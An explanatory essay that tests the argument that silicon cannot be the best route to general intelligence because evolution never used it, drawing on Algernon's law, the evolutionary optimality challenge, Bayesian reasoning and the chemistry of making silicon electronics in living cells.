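# Would evolution have used silicon if it were the best route to general intelligence?

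## The argument and its premises

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and solve problems across a wide range of tasks, at about the human level or above. Nearly all attempts to build one run on silicon chips, and some sceptics think the history of life counts against them. Life has had close to four billion years to evolve, and silicon was always available. It makes up about a quarter of the Earth's surface rock by weight and is far more plentiful there than carbon, according to an essay from Science Musings (1999). Yet every known brain is carbon-based. These sceptics reason that if silicon were the better material for thinking, some animal would be thinking with it by now. Since none is, they conclude that silicon must be the wrong material and that bigger computers made of it will not reach general intelligence either.

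### Selection, neurons, transistors and scaling

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in inherited ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that leave more descendants become common. Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants in its environment, and it is the only thing natural selection favours. A cleverer brain spreads if it raises fitness overall and dies out if it lowers it. No one directs this process, and it does not favour a half-formed organ for benefits that would arrive only in a million years. The phrase "evolution would have exploited silicon" is therefore shorthand for the claim that some lineage would have acquired silicon parts through inherited changes, and that its members would have outbred their relatives that lacked them.

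A neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre, and the fibre releases chemicals onto the next cells. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and runs on 12 watts. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives 20 watts, and both figures are about the power of a dim light bulb.

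Silicon computation means information processing by devices built from silicon transistors, which are switches with no moving parts. Chipmakers add traces of other elements to very pure silicon, a step called doping, so that different regions conduct differently. A voltage on one terminal of the transistor then turns the current between two others on or off. Transistors wired together form logic gates, and enough gates form a processor that can run any program that fits in its memory. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae with silica shells, do not count as silicon computers because they have no transistors.

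A neuron has about 1,000 input synapses on average in an adult and 10,000 in a newborn, and the blog post *Is intelligence substrate dependent* (2026) points out that chips lack the metal layers to bring that many wires to a single gate. The comparison is fair for physical wires, but a computer running an artificial neural network stores each connection as a number in memory and works through the numbers in turn, which takes time and energy but no extra metal.

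Those stored numbers are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them on large amounts of data until the outputs improve. Scaling means improving an AI system with more computation, data and parameters while keeping the basic method. Atilgan, a critic who thinks biology is a prerequisite for AGI, sums up the industry's bet as "Larger models, larger datasets, more parameters, more compute".

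### The argument in numbered form

The sceptic's reasoning has three premises and two conclusions.

- P1. If silicon computation were the best route to general intelligence, evolution would have exploited it long ago.
- P2. Evolution did not exploit it.
- C1. So silicon computation is not the best route to general intelligence.
- P3. If silicon computation is not the best route, scaling it will not reach general intelligence.
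- C2. So scaling silicon computation will not reach general intelligence.

The argument is valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept all three premises and reject the conclusions. P1 and P2 give C1 by modus tollens (if A then B; not B; so not A). For example, if rain would have made the street wet and the street is dry, then it has not rained. C1 and P3 then give C2 by modus ponens (if C then D; C; so D). Any fault must therefore lie in a premise. P2 is about as safe as an empirical claim can be, since biologists know of no organism that computes with transistors, so the premises left to examine are P1 and P3.

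However, the argument is valid only if "the best route" means the same thing from P1 to P3, and its meaning shifts easily. If "best" means using the least energy for an animal that has to find its own food, P1 sounds reasonable, because selection does tend to remove waste. But P3 then looks weak, because a company with a power station can use a route that needs far more energy than an antelope could find. If "best" loosely means "workable", P3 becomes true almost by definition. But P1 then becomes the claim that evolution would have exploited any workable route to general intelligence, even when brains already provided it, and hardly anyone would accept that.

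Which hardware is best for intelligence depends on whether one cares more about making identical copies or using little energy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes this trade-off in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise fabrication, but they allow exactly the same model to run on physically different machines. The alternative is to mimic biology, with very low-power analog hardware and a learning method that uses the quirks of one particular device.

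P1 also packs three claims into one. For evolution to have exploited silicon, all of these had to be true:

- Makeable: living things could produce the parts. Some organism would have had to purify silicon, dope it and lay it down in working patterns, at temperatures and in surroundings that its own cells could survive.
- Reachable: small inherited steps led there in the time available. Each step had to hold its own against the competition, because selection gives no advance on future benefits.
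- Favoured: the result would have raised fitness. The finished silicon brain had to repay its owner for the food, the growing time and the risk that it cost.

A material could be the best route to general intelligence and still be missing from every organism on Earth if it failed any one of the three conditions.

P1 as written also leaves no room for luck. A more cautious sceptic would settle for "evolution probably would have exploited it", and the quantity to estimate is then a probability, r: the probability that evolution would have produced silicon thinkers by now if silicon were the best route to general intelligence. Because the three conditions have to hold together, r can be no higher than the product of three probabilities:

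r ≤ P(makeable) × P(reachable, given makeable) × P(favoured, given both)

where each probability assumes that silicon is in fact the best route. Even odds at every stage would already bring r down to one in eight. Those odds are only an illustration, but they show why a premise that sounds nearly certain as a single sentence can become much less so once someone takes it apart.

### Three different conclusions

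People who reason this way tend to switch between three conclusions: that silicon cannot be intelligent, that it is a worse material than neurons, and that more computation is not enough.

The claim that silicon cannot be intelligent is a claim about what is possible. On this view, intelligence depends on the substrate, the physical material that carries out a computation or underlies a mind, so no arrangement of chips could be intelligent. Stiefel and Coggan attribute a view like this to Roli and colleagues, who hold that only biological organisms can show agency and that nothing else can therefore reach a high level of cognition. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes nearly the opposite view, that brains process information and are therefore "very literally" computers. If that is right, a material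 matters only for how well it runs the computation. The numbered argument is separate from this dispute, because C1 concerns only the best route to general intelligence, and silicon could be a worse route that still leads there.

The claim that silicon is a worse material than neurons usually rests on energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer draws, according to a 2026 review, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. Stiefel and Coggan estimate a much larger gap, starting from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain time took more than eight hours to compute. At that power per neuron, simulating as many neurons as a human brain has would take 2.7 gigawatts. After correcting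 for the simulation's slowness, they rate the brain 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as the chips. (Their inputs give about a quarter of that, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts, their figure for the brain's power, is 2.25 × 10⁸ and they print 9 × 10⁸, but the error hardly matters at this scale.) They calculate that a machine three times as capable as one human brain would need about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

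The figure measures the energy a chip needs to imitate a neuron's biology. It also measures the energy needed for intelligence only if intelligence requires a comparable amount of computation, which Stiefel and Coggan assume. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, and they allow a thousandfold saving for leaving out the biological detail, but they insist that the same amount of computation has to happen somewhere. They consider silicon worse than living tissue, but they reject the claim that it cannot be intelligent. They do not rule out superintelligence in principle, and they explicitly disagree with Roli and colleagues.

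"More computation is not enough" is a claim about method. Atilgan objects to the assumption that enough scale will turn narrow pattern matching into genuine cognition. Someone could share that doubt and still think chips are an excellent material that needs a better algorithm. The same doubt would apply to a vat of living neurons, since adding more of them would not help if they were badly organised. The fact that animals have no transistors is evidence about a material, if it is evidence of anything, and we can learn very little from it about whether a particular way of training networks will stop producing gains. Only P3 connects the claim about material to the claim about method.

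The three conclusions also depend on different evidence. A single generally intelligent computer would refute the claim that silicon cannot be intelligent, but not the claim that neurons are the better material. If scaling alone had produced that computer, it would also refute the claim that more computation is not enough.

### Who argues this way

No named author appears to have published the whole argument from P1 to C2. People make it in comment threads and conversation, sometimes by asking why anybody expects to use something entirely different to match in a few lifetimes what evolution took millions of years to produce. A few writers have published similar arguments.

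The Substack essay *Against Entropy* contrasts the history of life with a claim about scale by the investor Marc Andreessen. It traces that history from stars to carbon to cells, and then, "after almost four billion years of trial and error", to nervous systems and minds. This supports P2 but does not establish P1, because a record of the route that led to minds does not show whether there were others.

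The astronomer Caleb Scharf comes closer to an inference from absence, in his case the absence of alien machines. If civilisations explore the galaxy with self-replicating machines, it is odd that none have turned up here. Scharf (2020), in *Is Biology Best?*, first suggests that nobody ever built such machines or that we have missed the evidence. He then speculates that perhaps only carbon chemistry can manage robust self-replication and repair, writing, "Nuts and bolts, silicon and electrons simply don't do it." He raises this only as a "what if", and it concerns reproduction, not thinking. If it were true, it would weaken P1. Data centres do not need to reproduce, but evolution could hardly have used a material that cannot copy or repair itself, however good it might be for thought.

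Among AI researchers, Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, comes closest to making this argument. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that computation is physical and that energy limits it in animals and machines alike. On this account, calories limit brain size, and because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, her gut could not supply enough energy if human brains were any bigger. Dettmers concludes that human intelligence is already at a physical limit and adds that "We are close to reaching the same limits for digital computation." He uses the evolved brain as an example of a limit. But the energy a pregnant woman can get from food has no bearing on how much a power grid can deliver, so the case against chips has to rest on separate claims. The main ones are that moving data to and from memory increasingly requires relatively more resources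 and that graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, have stopped improving in any way that matters.

In earlier forum comments, posted as tim_dettmers, the same researcher moved within a few lines from arguing that silicon is a worse material to arguing that AGI is impossible. Dettmers claimed that the brain packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer we could ever design, that a silicon copy would overheat, and that AGI is therefore "physically impossible with classical computers". This conclusion depends largely on how AGI is defined. Dettmers wanted a system that makes no silly mistakes, and conceded that more ordinary forecasts would apply if stupid mistakes were allowed and the machine only had to solve problems better than humans on average. Dettmers still considered AI useful, and in January 2026, a month after declaring that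 AGI would not happen, advised readers that agents should write more than 90% of their code and text.

The energy arguments of Dettmers and of Stiefel and Coggan don't depend on P1. They would be just as strong or as weak if some animal had evolved transistors. P1 adds the idea that evolution's failure to use something counts against it. A related but more careful idea is the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to have it?

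## When "evolution would have found it" is sound reasoning

The evolutionary optimality challenge comes from the literature on human enhancement, the use of drugs, surgery and genetic changes that might make healthy people cleverer, stronger or longer-lived. It is closely related to P1, and it is often a good guide there. The reasons it works for a drug or a mutation also help show when it would fail for a chip.

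### Algernon's law

In *Algernon's Law*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) proposed an early version: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically boosted intelligence does not last.

Mutations keep happening. If a single mutation made people much cleverer and did them no harm, its carriers would leave more descendants than their neighbours, and after enough generations everyone would have it. So if a simple change gives a large boost and most people still lack it, it probably harms fitness more than it helps. Yudkowsky claimed that human brains, though imperfect, sit at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, and that the major simple mutations had probably all occurred already.

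*Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997), a mailing-list post about drugs meant to improve thinking, describes several ways that greater intelligence could be a disadvantage. A mob might kill the genius, or the genius might lose interest in having children. A bigger brain might not fit through the birth canal, or might need more food than its owner could find. The post's main concern, though, is that improving one mental ability would weaken another. Suppose an ability works by looking ahead through a branching tree of possibilities, with two options at each step. In this toy model, looking ten steps ahead takes about 1,000 neurons, and another 1,000 neurons add only an eleventh step. Doubling the neurons improves the ability by 10%, while the ability that lost those neurons may be ruined.

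The pseudonymous essayist gwern (2013) applied the idea to drugs and brain training in *Algernon's Law* and concluded that a healthy young person with an IQ in the 130s (the average is 100) can do nothing to raise their underlying intelligence by 20 points. Test scores are easier to raise than underlying intelligence. Dual n-back, a memory exercise in which people track moving squares on a grid, at first seemed to make people more intelligent. Critics suspected that it mostly taught them to handle shapes on grids, which is what some intelligence tests measure. Later studies with a wider range of tests tended to find smaller gains, as one would expect from Algernon's law.

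The law has exceptions, and Yudkowsky, who named it, called it a tool, not a physical law like the speed of light. A designer can combine several changes that each do harm alone but work well together, whereas evolution would need eons to assemble them. Although the law closely resembles P1, Yudkowsky's 1997 post lists "replacing neurons with transistors and axons with optical fibers" among the possible ways around it (axons are the long fibres that carry a neuron's pulses).

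Other people have since stretched the law to cover any improvement to the human body, by any method. This confuses changes that are easy for a surgeon or a chemist with changes that are easy to make genetically. Selection should already have made only the second kind. The essay *What is Algernon's Law?* gives the example of iodised salt. Adding a little iodine to table salt has greatly improved public health, and evolution had no way to do that.

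### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned a similar idea into a procedure for judging proposed enhancements. Before trying a drug that improves memory, for example, a doctor would ask why people have not already evolved to produce something with the same effect. Bostrom and Sandberg recommend caution because medicine often fails even at repairing bodies, which ought to be easier than improving healthy ones. But they think the question sometimes has a good answer. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version, sorts the good answers into three kinds, which it calls altered tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary incapacity.

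Altered tradeoffs are cases where a trait was not worth having in the environment in which a species evolved but would be now. Hunter-gatherers had to watch for predators and enemies, whereas office workers have to concentrate on spreadsheets for hours. A drug that strengthens concentration but reduces wider awareness could therefore help office workers, even though the same change might have got their ancestors killed. Bostrom and colleagues are warier of drugs that reduce sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and someone who does not know what else it does cannot tell whether the tradeoff has changed.

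Value discordance is a mismatch between fitness and what people want. Humans have no natural off-switch for fertility because people who could stop having children at will would probably have had fewer. Many people value contraception because it gives them that control. A design can serve fitness very well and still be easy to improve by another standard. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could convert a new BMW into a crude rain collector.

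Evolutionary incapacity covers traits that would have raised fitness but did not evolve. Evolution may be fundamentally unable to produce such a trait, be stuck at a local optimum, or not yet have caught up.

A fundamental inability means that living things cannot produce the trait at all. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but, according to Bostrom and colleagues, cannot join them into continuous metal. This would explain why humans don't have titanium skeletons, however useful they might have been.

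Their example of a local optimum is the appendix. It is easily infected, and appendicitis is life-threatening without surgery or antibiotics, so our ancestors might have been better off without one. But a small appendix is more likely to become infected than a large one. If so, gradually shrinking the appendix would have raised the risk of infection before eliminating it, and selection would have kept the appendix at its present size.

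Evolution can lag behind a change in conditions. Humans typically lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy. Dairy farming made the ability useful to adults, and selection has favoured it for the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, but only about 35% of adults worldwide have it so far. Other adults can take the missing enzyme as a pill.

Weak selection is very slow. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%, which takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. For humans that is about 230,000 years, at 25 years a generation. (They describe the mutation as recessive, which means that only people with two copies benefit, but 9,200 is the figure for a mutation whose every copy helps. A recessive one would need about ten million generations, because at first hardly anyone would have two copies.)

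Strong selection is much faster. In April 2026, a Harvard team led by Ali Akbari and David Reich published an analysis of ancient DNA from nearly 16,000 people who lived in West Eurasia over more than 10,000 years. Earlier studies had found only about 21 cases of selection spreading an advantageous gene variant, but this one found that selection had made hundreds of variants more or less common, according to Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought*. This makes it more likely that a simple and strongly beneficial mutation would have spread by now, as Algernon's law assumes. But it also shows that human genomes were still changing quickly in recent millennia, so they had not settled at an optimum.

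A lag of a few thousand years cannot explain the absence of silicon brains after almost four billion years of evolution. Bostrom and colleagues even allow that some traits that seem fundamentally out of reach might conceivably have evolved over very long periods. Life had plenty of time to evolve silicon computers if there was a gradual route on which every step was beneficial. Better explanations may be chemistry, harmful intermediate steps and the resources required.

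### What the challenge implies about silicon

Bostrom and colleagues give a fast silicon chip that helps a brain to compute as one example of fundamental inability. They think evolution could probably not have produced one, however useful it might have been for thinking. Another example is a theoretical design for artificial red blood cells, which would let a person hold their breath for 3.8 hours but relies on materials and pressures that evolution did not have. They make the claim about chips in a single sentence and give no chemistry to support it, so it is an informed opinion that still needs checking.

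They also add a condition to the argument that "evolution could not have made it." Evolution must have been unable to produce the same effect by any means, not only by the one an engineer has in mind. Suppose someone wants a skeleton that breaks less easily. The fact that no cell can make titanium does not meet this condition, because bodies could have grown thicker bones instead. Perhaps they did not because the extra strength was not worth having, and in that case a titanium skeleton might not be worth having either.

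Chips would give an animal more or better thinking, but neurons offer other ways to get it, such as larger brains. Showing that cells cannot make chips explains why no animal has them, but not why animals did not become cleverer by other means. Perhaps a larger brain would have needed too much food, or the extra abilities had little use. For example, Bostrom and colleagues note that there has been little specific selection for literacy or formal mathematics. A hunter-gatherer who could do arithmetic as well as a calculator would have had few chances to benefit from it.

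P1, however, is about one particular means. The sceptic infers from the absence of silicon brains that silicon is a worse route to general intelligence than neurons. That inference fails if no organism could have made a silicon computer, whatever evolution could have achieved with carbon. The condition about other means matters for the stronger claim that a silicon brain would have raised an animal's fitness if its cells could have built one.

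The weight of the challenge depends on what people know about the trait. If nobody can think of a plausible reason why it did not evolve, Bostrom and colleagues advise great caution, but not always giving up. If evolution could easily have produced the trait, conditions have not changed, and people want from it what selection would have favoured, they take its absence as a strong reason to expect failure. If there is a convincing explanation of why the trait would not have evolved even if it were beneficial, its absence no longer gives any special reason for pessimism, although the project can still fail for ordinary reasons. One such explanation is enough, so accepting P1 amounts to assuming in advance that nobody will find one for silicon.

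The challenge also has less force when the proposal is to build a separate machine. Bostrom and Sandberg devised it for changes to a living body, where an improvement in one place can do hidden damage in another. For example, mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. A data centre can fail in many ways, but it does not have to work inside an animal that evolved without it. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* similarly argues that sceptics who expect the tradeoffs in human thinking to limit AI are partly confusing facts about evolved brains with facts about intelligence in general.

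### How much an absence proves

Not seeing something is strong evidence that it isn't there only if you would probably have seen it otherwise. After looking round a small garden, you can be confident that it contains no elephant, but not that it contains no flea. Similarly, the absence of silicon thinkers is strong evidence that silicon isn't the best route to general intelligence only if r, the probability that they would have evolved if it were, is high.

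Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 50% means odds of 1. To update the odds, one multiplies them by

P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The claim here is that silicon is the best route, and the evidence is that no silicon thinkers evolved. If the claim is true, the probability of finding none is 1 − r. If it is false, assume for now that silicon thinkers would certainly be absent, which makes the probability 1. Then

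odds after = odds before × (1 − r)

If the starting odds are even and r is 0.9, the odds fall from 1 to 0.1, and the probability that silicon is the best route falls from 50% to about 9%. If r is 0.01, the odds fall only to 0.99 and the probability to about 49.7%. The table adds values in between and a second column for someone who starts out fairly confident in silicon.

| r | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
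|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.125 | 46.7% | 77.8% |
| 0.01 | 49.7% | 79.8% |

Any value of r above zero lowers the probability, so the sceptic is right that the absence counts against silicon, and the disagreement is about how much. If each of the three conditions has even odds, r is one in eight, and a starting probability of 50% drops by only about three percentage points.

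The calculation favours the sceptic by assuming that silicon thinkers would certainly be absent if silicon were not the best route. Evolution can settle on a second-best design, as the appendix suggests, so silicon thinkers might have evolved even if neurons were better. If there was a 30% chance of that and r was 0.9, the odds that silicon is the best route would shrink by a factor of seven (0.1 / 0.7) instead of ten, and a 50% probability would become 12.5%.

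Nobody can work out r from the absence itself. Someone who argues that r must be low because no animal uses silicon, even though it is obviously the best route, has assumed what is in dispute. The estimate has to come from what chemists and biologists know about cells, mutations and the needs of animals.

If a simple mutation could raise intelligence without any drawback, evolution would very likely have found it. Cells already have everything they need to copy a changed gene and use it. The change takes one step, and selection favours it if greater intelligence helps its owner to leave descendants. In a large population the same mutation would probably arise many times, and at least one copy would spread. If people still lack it, the mutation most likely has a drawback after all. Yudkowsky formulated Algernon's law for this situation, and the reasoning is sound here.

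The probability can be low for a new material technology, even when some organisms do make the substance. Moulds produce penicillin. Humans who made their own would presumably have survived more infections before modern medicine, but no human population evolved to do so. Nobody concludes from this that penicillin is a poor antibiotic. A working silicon computer would need far more than one new molecule, so we can't simply reuse the value of r from the case of the simple mutation.

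For silicon, r can be no higher than the product of three probabilities: that a silicon computer is makeable, that it is reachable if makeable, and that it is favoured if both hold. If cells could dope silicon, they might first have used it for something simpler, such as a light sensor, which would have made a computer easier to reach. Estimating each condition separately would miss such links and could make the figure too low. The product is only a ceiling because, by chance, a useful mutation can disappear before it spreads or a promising lineage can die out.

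This gives the sceptic the harder task. For r to reach 0.9, all three probabilities must be very high, about 96.5% each if they are equal, but one low probability is enough to keep r low. If there was only a 1% chance that living things could make the parts, r is at most 0.01, and the absence of silicon brains can lower a starting probability of 50% only to about 49.7%.

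## Whether living things could make silicon electronics

Silicon has surrounded life for four billion years, but nearly all of it in the Earth's crust is bonded to oxygen. Oxygen makes up about 49% of the crust, according to Kiel University's lecture notes on chipmaking, *Materials and Processes for Silicon Technology*. Sand and quartz are silica (SiO₂), and most other rocks are silicates, which combine silicon and oxygen with other elements. A silicon transistor needs the element itself, separated from the oxygen. Pure silicon reacts so readily that chemists first obtained it only in 1824, and nobody had regular crystals of it until 1854.

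### Why silicon chemistry suits water badly

Petkowski, Bains and Seager (2020) report in *On the Potential of Silicon as a Building Block for Life* that breaking a bond between silicon and oxygen takes 452 kilojoules per mole, but breaking one between two silicon atoms takes only 222. The corresponding figures for carbon are 358 and 346, so carbon bonds with itself almost as strongly as with oxygen. This is why carbon can form long, stable chains in water, whereas silicon tends to end up as silica, an unreactive solid. Carbon's compound with two oxygen atoms, carbon dioxide, is a gas that plants can take from the air.

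Organisms build their carbon compounds by removing oxygen from carbon dioxide and adding hydrogen. Petkowski and colleagues calculated the energy needed to do the same with silica. A negative energy means the reaction releases energy.

| Atoms in the chain | From carbon dioxide (kJ/mol) | From silica (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −142 (methane) | +434 (silane) |
| 2 | −213 (ethane) | +881 (disilane) |
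| 3 | −295 (propane) | +1,316 (trisilane) |

Each extra silicon atom requires about 440 kilojoules per mole, and the product is unstable. Disilane catches fire in air at 0 °C, while ethane can be mixed with oxygen at 200 °C without reacting. Many compounds with silicon-silicon bonds break down almost instantly in water. In every known organism, silicon atoms bond only with oxygen, as silica or as silicic acid, the form in which silica dissolves.

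Petkowski and colleagues conclude that life based mainly on silicon is implausible in every environment they examined. Concentrated sulfuric acid would allow a wider range of silicon compounds than water does, but even there carbon would dominate. But P1 requires much less than silicon-based life. A carbon-based animal can have bones full of calcium, and might in principle have a brain full of silicon. Petkowski and colleagues also say that a high energy requirement is never an absolute barrier to life. P1 depends on whether ordinary cells could carry out the same steps as chipmakers.

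### From sand to transistor

Chipmakers begin with an electric furnace full of quartz sand and coal. At about 2,000 °C the carbon takes the oxygen and escapes as carbon monoxide:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

The result is about 99% pure, and most of it goes to steelmakers.

No cell could survive that heat, but cells have another way to remove oxygen. They do it to carbon dioxide at ordinary temperatures, with proteins that hand over electrons. The reduction potential of such a protein, measured in volts, shows how strongly it gives its electrons away, and a more negative number means more strongly. Hydrogen gas has a potential of −0.414 volts in neutral water, according to *Microbial electron transport and energy conservation*, and in some bacteria the iron-sulfur proteins called ferredoxins reach about −0.5. *Heterologous synthesis of a simplified nitrogenase analog in Escherichia coli* describes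 a ferredoxin with an unusually low potential of −0.675. Silica needs about −1.4. (This follows from the figures of Petkowski and colleagues. Silane contains 57 kilojoules per mole more than its elements, so turning silica into silicon with hydrogen takes 434 − 57 = 377. Shared among four electrons, that is 94 each, or 0.98 volts beyond hydrogen.)

A cell could supply the extra energy. Nitrogenase, the enzyme with which some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, uses two molecules of the cellular fuel ATP for each electron. ATP supplies roughly 50 kilojoules per mole in a living cell, so two molecules per electron would cover the gap between −0.5 and −1.4 volts. Each silicon atom would then take eight molecules of ATP, which is a lot but still feasible. The bigger difficulty is that electrons at −1.4 volts can also turn water into hydrogen. An enzyme would have to keep water away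 from the electrons until they reached the silicon, and then away from the silicon itself.

Chemists have already carried out the final reaction, which produces crystalline silicon, without furnace heat. *Direct Electrodeposition of Crystalline Silicon at Low Temperatures* reports silicon crystals more than 500 nanometres across, grown at 80 °C, a temperature at which some bacteria thrive. An electric current strips the chlorine from silicon tetrachloride at the surface of a pool of liquid gallium (Gu, 2013, *Temperature-dependent Electrodeposition of Crystalline Si Prepared by an Electrochemical Liquid-Liquid-Solid Growth Process*). The silicon dissolves in the gallium until the metal can hold no more, and then crystals form. Stephen Maldonado, who led the work, hopes eventually to turn sand into crystalline silicon in one step, and says in *Liquid metal makes silicon crystals at record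 low temperatures* (2013) that no fundamental law rules this out.

This is good evidence that making silicon does not physically require a furnace, and that industry uses one because it is convenient. But the reaction takes place in an organic solvent, because silicon tetrachloride breaks down almost instantly in water, and Petkowski and colleagues note that life cannot make silicon-chlorine bonds in water. Commercial silicon tetrachloride is also usually a by-product of purifying furnace-made silicon, so only the last stage happens at low temperature.

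Raw silicon is far too impure for electronics. Doping often adds less than one foreign atom for every million of silicon, and 1% impurities would overwhelm its effect. Chipmakers purify silicon by first reacting it with hydrogen chloride at around 300 °C to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 31.8 °C. They distil this and pass it with hydrogen over silicon rods at roughly 1,000 °C. Silicon from the gas builds up on the rods at about a kilogram an hour. Kiel University estimates that the process makes the silicon about a billion times purer. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Production Processes* gives electronic-grade silicon a purity of ten or eleven nines, which means one foreign atom in 10 billion to 100 billion.

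Cells are good at separating elements, but not as good as silicon electronics would require. A potassium channel, a protein pore in the cell membrane, typically lets through fewer than one sodium ion for every thousand potassium ions. In theory, three such filters in a row would achieve a billionfold purification. But proteins sort substances dissolved in water, and silicon turns back into silicic acid when it dissolves. A cell might purify the silicic acid first and then remove the oxygen, but it would still have to keep sodium, iron and everything else in the cell out of the growing silicon.

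Chips also need silicon in a single crystal. MicroChemicals' *From Quartz Sand to High-Purity Silicon* explains that the boundaries between the grains of ordinary purified silicon act as electronic impurities, which makes that silicon unsuitable for microelectronics. Manufacturers therefore melt it at 1,414 °C, dip in a small seed crystal and pull the seed slowly upwards so that the melt solidifies onto it as a single crystal. Liquid silicon attacks every known material, including the silica vessel that holds it, which lasts long enough only because it dissolves slowly.

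A cell could not hold molten silicon, but many living things grow crystals. A sea urchin's spine behaves like a single crystal of calcite, which grows from ions in the animal's body and is stable in seawater. A simple silicon switch also does not need a perfect crystal. Many flat screens use transistors made of amorphous silicon, whose atoms have no regular order, although they switch much more slowly than those in a processor.

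Silicon can be doped while it grows. Kiel University describes a reactor that receives around 100 litres of hydrogen a minute but only millilitres of a gas containing phosphorus or arsenic. Cells have plenty of phosphorus, but they would need to put the right amount in the right place in elemental silicon, where a phosphorus atom can supply a free electron.

Manufacturers make the pattern by projecting light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etching away the silicon or glass that the coating leaves exposed, and repeating this for many layers. Organisms compare best with manufacturers at this step. Diatoms, a type of alga, build silica shells with regular pores, in some species only about 50 nanometres wide, and each species has its own design. *Chemical reduction of three-dimensional silica micro-assemblies into microporous silicon replicas* (2007) describes how chemists turned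 such shells into silicon. The chemists heated the shells to 650 °C in magnesium gas, which removed the oxygen from the silica, and then dissolved the resulting magnesium oxide. The silicon kept the shape of the shell, and its electrical properties changed quickly when it was exposed to nitric oxide gas, so it might work as a sensor. Elemental silicon can therefore have a biological pattern, but in this case the diatom made only the patterned silica shell and chemists converted it to silicon.

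The last stage is to connect the transistors with continuous metal, which bacteria cannot make, as Bostrom and colleagues noted. A bare metal wire in salty body fluid would also leak current and tend to corrode.

A bare silicon circuit would not last in the body either. Silicon reacts with water to form silicic acid and hydrogen, and engineers use this reaction to make medical implants that dissolve after use. *Bioresorbable Materials on the Rise* reports that silicon films 100 nanometres thick dissolved completely within 24 hours in cow serum at 37 °C. In a weaker salt solution, the rate was about 3 nanometres a day. *Implanted Flexible Electronics* uses the slower rate to estimate that a transistor film of the same thickness would dissolve in a human body in about a month, but the serum result suggests that it could happen much sooner. A dense coating can slow this down, and an organism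 that makes silica already has a suitable material. However, biological silica is usually porous, so the coating would have to be denser than the silica most organisms make.

### What organisms make from silicon

Diatoms take in silicic acid from the water, concentrate it and turn it into solid silica inside a membrane-bound compartment, all at the temperature of the water. Sponges join dissolved silicate molecules into the silica of their skeletons using silicatein, which *Evaluation of Fluorescence-Based Screening Assays* describes as one of the few enzymes involved in silicon metabolism. Such enzymes can make and break silicon-oxygen bonds, but they only swap one oxygen atom for another. The silicon stays bonded to oxygen, which would have to be removed to make the silicon for a transistor.

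Living things do make sophisticated optical parts. The Venus' flower basket, a deep-sea sponge, anchors itself with glass fibres that are several centimetres long and roughly as thick as a human hair. Joanna Aizenberg and colleagues reported in 2003 that these fibres guide light much as telecommunications cables do. The sponge makes them in cold water, and they contain traces of sodium, a useful impurity that makes the glass bend light more strongly. It is hard to tell whether the sponge gains anything from the light. Although a glass fibre can carry a signal, it cannot switch one as a transistor does.

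Enzymes altered in the laboratory can join carbon to silicon, which no natural enzyme was known to do. Kan, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Directed Evolution of Cytochrome c for Carbon–Silicon Bond Formation*, started with a protein from a hot-spring bacterium. The protein normally carries electrons, but it could already form these bonds. Its active part, an iron-containing group called haem, made only four product molecules per catalyst molecule on its own. The researchers changed the protein one amino acid at a time near the iron and kept the best version from each round. One change raised the yield to 550 product molecules per enzyme, and three raised it to more than 1,500, over 15 times the total for the best synthetic catalysts for that type of reaction. The enzyme worked at room temperature in neutral water, and in living *E. coli* bacteria it made 3,410 product molecules per enzyme.

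Frances Arnold, who led the laboratory, told Caltech that "Nature could have done this herself if she cared to." That seems fair for the carbon-silicon bond itself, since three mutations were enough. But the researchers gave the enzyme synthetic silanes, in which the silicon was already free of oxygen. Petkowski and colleagues also object that the experiments show that biochemistry can form the bond, but not how it could get a silane from silica.

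Later work has extended the range of reactions. *Machine learning-guided co-optimization of fitness and diversity facilitates combinatorial library design* used a computer model to choose promising variants of the same bacterial protein, and found more that form carbon-silicon bonds. Another group evolved enzymes that break these bonds in siloxanes, synthetic compounds with a silicon-oxygen backbone. One of the researchers told Chemistry World that none of the enzymes had a yield as high as 20%.

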